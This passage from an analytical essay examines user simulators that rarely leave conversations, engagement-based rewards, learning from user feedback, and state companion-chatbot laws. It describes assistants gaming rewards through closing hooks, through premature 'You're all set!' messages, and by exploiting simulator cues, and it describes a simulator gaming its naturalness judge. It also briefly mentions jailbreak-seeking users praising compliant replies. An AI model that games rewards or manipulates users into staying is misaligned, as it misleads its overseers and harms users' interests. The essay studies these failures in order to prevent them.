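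The first row shows that some current assistants do end conversations. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, ended 91% of them. UserLM-8b, which had been good at recognizing where real users stopped, ended only 38%. In the earlier test it only had to read real conversations and decide whether to stop, but here it had to write every user message. It may have strayed so far from the task that it never reached a natural ending.

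The last row shows the share of valid conversations, meaning those that end with the stop marker, convey at least 80% of the requirements, avoid basic errors such as switching roles, and are classified as human-written by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met all four conditions 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best simulator released by other researchers. Real conversations passed only 80.2% of the time, so the test is imperfect, but the gap between UserLM-2.0 and real users is still large. For tasks with seven requirements, the figures were 13% for UserLM-2.0 and 82% for real users.

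UserLM-2.0 is a clear improvement in how simulated users talk, but it wasn't trained to give up. It gained 0.2 points for ending the conversation after conveying every requirement, lost 0.2 for ending it earlier, and neither gained nor lost points if it never ended it. Leaving early in frustration therefore scored worse than staying until the turn limit, which was five turns in training. The 0.2-point reward depended only on what the simulated user had said, so it could earn the reward by leaving after a useless answer.

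Many of the people who gave up already could not be identified in the data. Gul and colleagues removed conversations with only one user message, which excluded people who left after the first reply. They then used language models to infer each user's requirements from the conversation. If someone wanted five changes to a cover letter but gave up after asking for two, the record lists only those two requirements and counts both as conveyed.

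The model that judged whether messages sounded human received only the user's side of the conversation. Gul and colleagues had found that including the assistant's replies made simulated conversations too easy to detect. But without the replies, the model couldn't determine whether the user had left because of a good answer, a bad one or no answer.

### Why simulators stay

People leave a conversation by not replying, but a language model simulating a user produces output whenever a program prompts it. To leave, it has to output a stop marker instead of another message. Training as an assistant probably makes this less likely, because it rewards responsive and cooperative replies.

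Chen found signs of this cooperativeness in conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Chen gave a simulator each real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the parent's next message and compared it with the real one. In one case, the parent had written "Busy" and the simulator wrote "How much?" Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. These parents seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones.

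A language model assigned these labels, although a judge from a different company gave similar results. The comparison also used only points where the real parent had replied, so it measures reluctance to buy rather than failure to reply. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also finds that simulators in customer service are too polite and cooperative, which creates an "easy mode" for the agents tested on them.

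Chen blames training that rewards helpful replies and contains few examples of people losing interest. That explanation is plausible, but Chen didn't compare models before and after such training. Naous and colleagues provide some indirect support. The user models they trained from a plain text predictor matched real users' messages better than those they trained from a finished assistant.

A simulated user also has no bus to catch or competing app to open, unless its designer adds such things. In the model with an impulsive and a reflective self, people leave partly because they could be doing something more valuable. Without such alternatives, a twentieth question gives the simulator no more reason to end the conversation than the first.

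Some designs rule out leaving at certain points. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated user end the conversation after the assistant acts, but assumes that the user always answers a clarifying question. Instructing a simulated user to pursue a goal has a similar effect, since one that must book a flight has no reason to decide that the trip isn't worth the trouble.

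Training a simulated user on real logs helps only partly, because the logs don't record why people left. The model may learn to predict when people stop without learning what the assistant did to cause it.

### What the assistant can't learn

Suppose a person leaves with the same probability p after every reply. The average conversation then lasts 1/p turns, so an improvement that lowers p from 0.15 to 0.10 lengthens the average by half, from 6.7 turns to 10. With a limit of 20 turns, the averages would be 6.4 and 8.8, so the difference would still be easy to see.

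A simulator that never leaves takes 20 turns in both cases, so the difference can't affect training. One advantage is that a reward for length can't teach an assistant to prolong conversations, since they always reach the limit. But the assistant also can't learn that it is driving people away.

Suppose an assistant can either guess what the user wants and be right 70% of the time, or ask five questions first and always be right. Under the old reward of 20 points for success minus one per turn, guessing earns 13 points on average. Asking earns 14 if the user never leaves, so training favors asking. If real people have a 15% chance of leaving after each question, only 44% of them get the answer, and the average reward for asking falls to 4.7.

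For the same reason, simulated users may make sales pressure look more effective than it is. After a sales pitch, 75.2% of simulated parents in Chen's study seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 45.3% of real ones. After a neutral question, the shares were nearly equal, at 4.7% and 3.5%. When the agent pushed for a decision, 10.7% of simulated parents resisted, compared with 18.9% of real ones. Chen didn't train an agent on these simulators, but an agent trained on their reactions would probably overestimate how well pressure works.

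A simulator that sometimes leaves can cause a different problem if its exits depend on superficial features of the reply. For example, a simulator might leave with a probability of 0.30 after a reply that ends in a statement and 0.05 after one that ends in a question, while real people leave with a probability of 0.15 either way. If the reward favors long conversations, the assistant can learn to end every reply with a question instead of a statement. With a 20-turn limit, the average simulated conversation then grows from 3.3 turns to 12.8, while conversations with real people stay the same length.

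An assistant that loses points for each turn could exploit a simulator by getting it to end the conversation early. If the simulator tends to leave after the message "You're all set!", the assistant can learn to write this before the task is finished. A reward for task success would discourage this when a program can check the result, but not when the only evidence of success is that the user left.

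Models can learn such cues. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to recognize gullible simulated users. Gul and colleagues had a related problem while training their simulator. When they used a fixed model to judge its naturalness, the simulator earned the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, but its conversations didn't become more natural. They had to keep retraining the judge on the simulator's latest conversations, and an assistant's developers might have to update their simulator in the same way.

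### Teaching simulators to leave

Training a model on users' messages is the most direct remedy, and UserLM-8b's F1 score shows that it can work. However, a simulator trained this way can have new faults that are mistaken for realism. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but some of the drop may have occurred because UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o.

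A simpler approach is to write rules for giving up into the simulator's prompt. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users to produce training conversations for assistants. Each simulated user keeps a written record of its mood, trust in the assistant and unresolved goals, and considers whether continuing is worthwhile before it replies. Its instructions are to stop when it has met its goal, its frustration peaks or it has nothing left to ask, and to do so "abruptly if that fits".

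These rules allow for reasons to leave that a simple goal check misses. But the same prompt gives the simulator a suggested length of about 4 to 8 turns for a practical task and 5 to 20 for an open-ended conversation. In 6,330 of the resulting conversations, simulated users averaged 10.3 messages per conversation, which may reflect the suggested ranges more than the assistant's behavior. Wang and colleagues checked whether simulated users stayed in character and explored topics in depth, but those checks don't establish whether they left when real people would have.

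Other prompts are stricter or more detailed. *ChatChecker* (2025) tells its simulated user to end the conversation if there is no progress. *TRACER* (2026), which simulates potential customers, has the user choose at each turn between continuing, leaving contact details and exiting. It also rates the user's interest from 0 to 5, where 0 means the user exits.

Chen's results suggest that allowing a simulator to lose interest isn't enough to make it predict who will. When Chen told the simulator that it could be impatient, give perfunctory answers or not respond, its average resistance was about right, so a developer who checked only the averages would have thought the problem was solved. But the simulated versions of parents who later paid became too reluctant, and the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29 steps on a five-step scale of interest.

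A developer could also have a separate program, rather than the language model, decide when a simulated user leaves. The program would use the rate at which real users leave at each turn. If 1,000 real conversations reach a third turn and 180 of them end there, the program would end a simulated conversation at that turn with 18% probability. The language model would write the next message only if the user stayed. Because the rates come from real conversations, the simulated ones should have about the same average length.

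A simulator should also give each user their own probability of leaving, rather than use one rate for everyone. If every user left with a probability of 0.15 after each reply, fewer than one conversation in ten million would run past 100 turns, far fewer than on Chai. The overall rate can also fall during a conversation without anyone becoming more interested, because impatient users tend to leave earlier. If half the users leave with a probability of 0.30 after each reply and half with 0.05, the overall rate starts at 17.5% and drops to about 9.5% after five turns.

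Fitted departure rates also have to respond to what the assistant does. If they depend only on the turn number, a rude assistant keeps its simulated users as long as a helpful one does. But if they depend on features of the reply, the assistant can exploit any feature that correlates with staying, even one that doesn't cause people to stay. For example, people in real logs may leave less often after questions only because assistants ask more questions during long projects.

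An A/B test can reveal this kind of error. A developer could randomly assign real users to replies with or without a closing question and compare how often each group leaves. The simulator should predict that difference before anyone uses it to train an assistant. This is a harder test than matching the number of turns, which is one criterion used by the judge model in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026). That judge also penalizes simulators for ending the conversation immediately, which makes sense if the real user stayed but would be a mistake if the real user also left at once.

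Another option, which doesn't require the simulated user to leave, is to penalize the assistant for the effort it requires from the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant estimates how much an answer would improve its result and asks only if the gain outweighs the user's effort in reading the question and replying. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Someone still has to choose how heavily to weigh the user's effort, as with a penalty per turn, and a weight that suits a patient user may be far too low for someone in a hurry.

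Even a simulator that leaves exactly when people do wouldn't reveal why they leave. Suppose 100 people stop at the same point, 60 because they have what they need and 40 because they have given up. The simulator would reproduce all 100 exits, and a reward based on length would be the same for all of them. A designer can give each simulated user a reason for leaving, such as the frustration that Mind2Dialogue records. But that reason is part of the simulation, and Wang and colleagues caution that these records are "not measurements of a real user's mental state".

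## Making the signal interpretable, or leaving it out

A turn count is easier to interpret alongside other evidence, such as what the user wanted, what they wrote next, whether the task succeeded, and how they felt about the conversation a day later. Each kind of evidence separates some good turns from bad ones but fails in other cases. If the remaining errors seem too risky to train on, a developer may leave engagement out of the reward.

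### Evidence that gives length a sign

The easiest step is to sort conversations by purpose before comparing their lengths. In the invented example of the companion app and the help desk, the covariance between length and benefit was +12 on the app and −8 on the help desk. If one assistant serves both purposes equally often, and average length and benefit are the same for both, the pooled covariance is +2. If help-desk questions grow to 70% of conversations, the pooled covariance falls to −2 (0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 8), although the assistant hasn't changed. Sorting avoids this problem, but someone has to infer the purpose from the text, which can be difficult because a student and an engineer may ask for the same derivative in the same words.

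Length is also easier to interpret alongside an outcome that someone can check, such as whether the code passed its tests or the refund arrived. If long conversations mostly end in refunds, the developer can look for ways to shorten them, but if most end without one, the problem is more serious. Many conversations have no such outcome, and a substitute like "the customer didn't write again within a week" also counts people who gave up as successes.

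When there is nothing to check, the developer can ask users the next day whether the conversation was worth their time. By then, the pleasure of flattery or suspense may have faded. But the people who answer may not be typical. Suppose 60% of users were glad they had the conversation, and 10% of them answer, while only 4% of the other users do. Then 79% of the answers will be positive. People can also misjudge what helped them. For example, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to advice that flattered them.

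An experiment can detect induced turns without relying on anyone's judgment of the text. The developer removes closing hooks from the replies that a random half of users see. If conversations average 8 turns with hooks and 6.8 without, the hooks added an average of 1.2 turns per conversation. The average doesn't show how the extra turns were spread across users. Everyone may have sent about one more message, or a tenth of users may have sent twelve more. The experiment also covers only the hooks the developer thought of removing, and a crude filter will remove useful offers too. Asking both groups the next-day question would help show whether users were worse off without the extra turns.

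### Learning from what users write next

Users often show what kind of turn they are taking by complaining, rephrasing or moving on. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) proposes using such remarks as training data. It distinguishes five types: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. The paper reports 101 instances of feedback in 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. Only nine were praise, so a developer who uses only praise will miss most of the feedback.

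They then had a language model label about 334,000 conversations, which produced nearly 174,000 examples. On the hand-labeled conversations, only 43% of the passages the model flagged were real feedback, and it found 58% of all the real feedback. Some of the errors are understandable. After a chatbot explained how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labeled this a request for something missing from the answer, while the human annotator considered it a new question.

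Training on the replies that users had praised seemed to help. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the original models had only learned to predict text, so training on almost any decent chat replies might have improved them.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found the feedback harder to use. Praise sometimes marked bad replies, because users tended to praise chatbots for complying with inappropriate requests. Many of the praised replies in the LMSYS data were responses to attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

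They also tested whether the content of complaints helps with training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to old user messages, either with or without seeing the user's complaint about the original reply, and trained two small models on the results. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench uses short questions written for testing, while WildBench uses longer, more complex requests from real users.

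| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random messages | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions, but on the long ones it scored worst of the three training methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

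*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports better results from a similar method. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote its own replies in response to users' complaints, then learned to prefer the rewrites to the originals. Training raised the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the Llama model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones from 32.5% to 52.0%. Training on rewrites made without the complaints gave 46.3%, so the complaints seem to account for about six points of the gain.

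Filtering mattered more. The researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. The gain on their test of real user requests was 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. A developer who learns from complaints this way therefore still needs a separate measure of quality.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply to Liu and colleagues in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, arguing that the fault lies in the evaluation. They planted errors in good answers and had models revise them. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. A stronger Gemini model then compared Gemini 3 Flash's revisions made with and without feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred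 it just 54.6% of the time. It tended to miss the errors that the reviser had missed.

This is fairly convincing because the researchers planted the errors and so knew what was wrong. Their results on real conversations are weaker. A revision succeeded if it addressed the user's complaint, which favors the revision written with the complaint in view. The automated check for this agreed with human annotators only slightly better than chance. The researchers also found that about half of real feedback shouldn't change the answer for everyone. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is telling the assistant about their diet rather than pointing out a mistake.

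Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels. Their method has the model reread its own reply with the user's next message in view, and compares how likely each token would have been with and without that message:

signal for a token = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

If the user writes "make it more formal", the probability of opening an email with "Hey" might fall from 0.40 to 0.10. The signal is then log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. If the user instead asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely change and the signal is close to zero. A new request therefore counts neither for nor against the reply, whereas the same reply would count as good under a continuation label. The final reply has no signal because no message follows it.

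Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9. With randomly chosen conversations, the score rose only to 50.7, and performance on math and coding fell slightly.

The method might still reinforce a hook. If a reply ends with "Want to know the mistake that kills most basil?" and the user writes "Yes, what is it?", that message makes little sense without the teaser. A model shown the message in advance may assign the teaser a higher probability, and training would then reinforce it. The model may instead favor a reply that names the mistake, so a developer would need to test which happens. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could deliberately steer a model toward unsafe behavior, because the method can't distinguish good feedback from malicious feedback.

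Other recent work also avoids treating continuation as success. *WildReward* (2026) rates each user message on a five-point scale. "Okay, next question" is neutral by default, and a follow-up counts as positive only if it shows clear approval. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents on users' replies while the agents are in use. This lets an agent adapt quickly, but leaves less time for anyone to notice that it has learned the wrong thing.

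### One coding session, three verdicts

An invented session shows how much the scoring method matters. A user wants a script that renames photos by the date they were taken.

| Turns | What the user does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Asks for the script and answers a question about duplicate dates | Needed |
| 3–5 | Reports two crashes and an overwritten file | Repair |
| 6 | Confirms that it works and asks for the same with videos | Chosen |
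| 7 | Reports that the video times are an hour off | Repair |
| 8–9 | Asks how time zones work, then for an undo option | Chosen |
| 10 | Asks about "one setting that could delete your originals", which the assistant had hinted at | Induced |
| 11–12 | Asks for instructions and a weekly schedule | Chosen |

In a second session, the assistant makes no mistakes and uses no teaser, so the user gets the same things in only seven turns. In a third, the assistant makes the same mistakes with the photos, but the user leaves as soon as the script works, after five turns. The turn penalty below is the old formula of 20 points for success minus 1 per turn. The labeled score adds 1 for a chosen turn, subtracts 1 for a repair turn and 0.5 for an induced turn, and ignores needed turns.

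| Session | Raw length | With turn penalty | With labeled turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 12 turns | 12 | 8 | +0.5 |
| No mistakes, 7 turns | 7 | 13 | +5 |
| Mistakes, user leaves early, 5 turns | 5 | 15 | −3 |

Raw length favors the original session, which includes the mistakes. The turn penalty favors the session the user left early, because it penalizes turns the user took out of curiosity. Only the labeled score ranks the session without mistakes first.

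That result depends on accurate labels. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every message in a set of conversations, it caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. At that rate, the model would find one or two of the four repair turns here. If it counted the rest as chosen, the original session's score would rise from 0.5 to between 4.5 and 6.5, about the same as the score for the session without mistakes. Current models are probably better at this, but a developer should check their labels against human ones.

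Rewarding chosen turns also brings back the incentive to prolong conversations, since an assistant can learn to provoke questions that look spontaneous. It would be safer to subtract points for repair and hooks and give none for chosen turns. Even then, an assistant could avoid complaints by giving answers too vague to be wrong.

### Reward, limit or diagnostic

A developer can use engagement without maximizing it. Suppose an update removes hooks, which cuts turns by 15% and leaves next-day ratings unchanged. If the reward is *Q* + λ*E*, where *Q* is quality and *E* is engagement, the update lowers the reward, and further training will tend to restore the hooks.

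The developer could instead set a limit, such as maximizing *Q* as long as *E* stays above 95% of its current level. This would remove the incentive to raise engagement further but still block the update. When the best allowed version is at the limit, the limit acts like an engagement term, because the developer must give up some quality to keep engagement from falling below it. Facebook's reluctance to launch a change that substantially reduced meaningful interactions had a similar effect.

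An upper limit, such as a rule that the number of turns may rise by at most 5% unless next-day ratings also rise, would block many hooks. It could also block a model that tells better stories if few users answer the ratings survey.

If the team used the 15% drop only as a diagnostic, someone would read a few hundred conversations from each version to find out which turns had disappeared. This takes more staff time, and it works only if the readers are free to conclude that lower engagement is an improvement. They also need to investigate rises as carefully as falls, because a team that releases every version that raises engagement and inspects only those that lower it is still selecting for engagement.

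### The case for leaving engagement out of the reward

One reason to exclude engagement from the training signal is that a turn can be good or bad for the user. Defenders of an engagement term can reply that in some products, longer conversations are reliably better for users. People open a storytelling app to be entertained, so a story they abandon after two turns has probably failed. This is a fair point about existing conversations, but it doesn't show that making them longer would help.

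The next premise is that training will teach the model to raise engagement in ways that don't help users, such as teasers and pleas to stay. A developer could penalize each known tactic, for example by using Huang and colleagues' definition of hooks, but the model would still be rewarded for finding tactics that the definition doesn't cover.

Leaving engagement out of training would matter less if developers could easily detect the harm and correct it. They can't detect it from engagement figures, but they sometimes can from next-day surveys and experiments that remove hooks. A company that ran these for every release would have a stronger case for using an engagement term, though it would also have better data to train on than engagement.

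The objections are strongest to the last premise, that developers can get the useful information in other ways. Abandoned conversations reveal failures that nothing else in the log does, because someone who leaves after a useless answer usually doesn't stop to complain. Discarding that information would be a mistake, but developers can use it without rewarding the model for keeping users in the conversation. They can sample conversations that ended suddenly, ask some of those users whether they got what they needed, and train the model on better answers to the questions it answered badly.

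Entertainment is harder, because long conversations may be what users want. If someone asks for an adventure that lasts all evening, an assistant that keeps wrapping up the plot is doing a bad job. Raters can judge whether a story is good and follows the user's wishes, so a quality score can reward this without counting turns. But raters who read only one scene may not notice that the story is dull by the tenth, when real users would leave. I expect leaving the signal out to reduce quality somewhat for these products, whereas the loss seems small for coding or customer service.

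### What companies say, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for, though it also tracks whether they return. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should not flatter users or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

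Meta takes the opposite position for its social chatbots. Nie and colleagues write that these models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics", although they kept predictions of user reactions out of reinforcement learning. Chai has also published its methods for lengthening conversations. Both companies are unusually open about this, which makes their products easier to study.

The Model Spec and the constitution mainly govern what a model should do in a conversation. A company could sincerely follow such a document and still choose among candidate models by how often people return. Outsiders can count hooks in a model's replies, but they can't see the terms in its reward, the weight on each, or the versions the company rejected. A low rate of hooks doesn't rule out a role for engagement, and a high rate could come from raters' preferences instead.

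An independent auditor could learn much more from the reward's components, the A/B results for rejected versions and the written reasons for each release. Even then, engagement could have influenced the labels behind a score the company calls "quality", so the auditor would need to trace where those labels came from.

### Laws on engagement-seeking design

Twelve American states have passed laws regulating companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. They mostly deal with disclosing that the user is talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

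California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part. A break reminder may shorten some very long sessions, but it doesn't stop a company from training a model to prolong other sessions.

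Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 939* (2026) would have gone further, requiring platforms to detect and prevent emotional dependence on chatbots with human-like features, and to put users' psychological well-being above the platform's interest in engagement or retention. It counted nudging users to return for companionship as a human-like feature, but exempted neutral offers of further help. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, lists the bill as dead on April 17, 2026.

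Three days earlier, the governor had approved a narrower law, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), whose chatbot provisions take effect on July 1, 2027. It bars operators from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" to increase engagement. These rewards, such as badges, go to the user and are unrelated to the reward used in training. Operators must also take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from simulating emotional dependence in conversations with minors, which could cover a line like "I'll be so lonely without you". The attorney general can seek penalties of at least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, but users can't sue under the law.

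This law would probably allow a teaser at the end of a recipe, even if the user were a child. It also exempts several kinds of product, including voice assistants on consumer devices and chatbots limited to a narrow topic. Exemptions are disputed elsewhere too. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that leave out some of their key products.

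The rules are still changing quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced this year, and ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that New York adopted broader restrictions in late October. Nebraska's new law doesn't require companies to disclose what they reward in training or how they choose which model to release, so the state's attorney general would have to get that information through an investigation or lawsuit.
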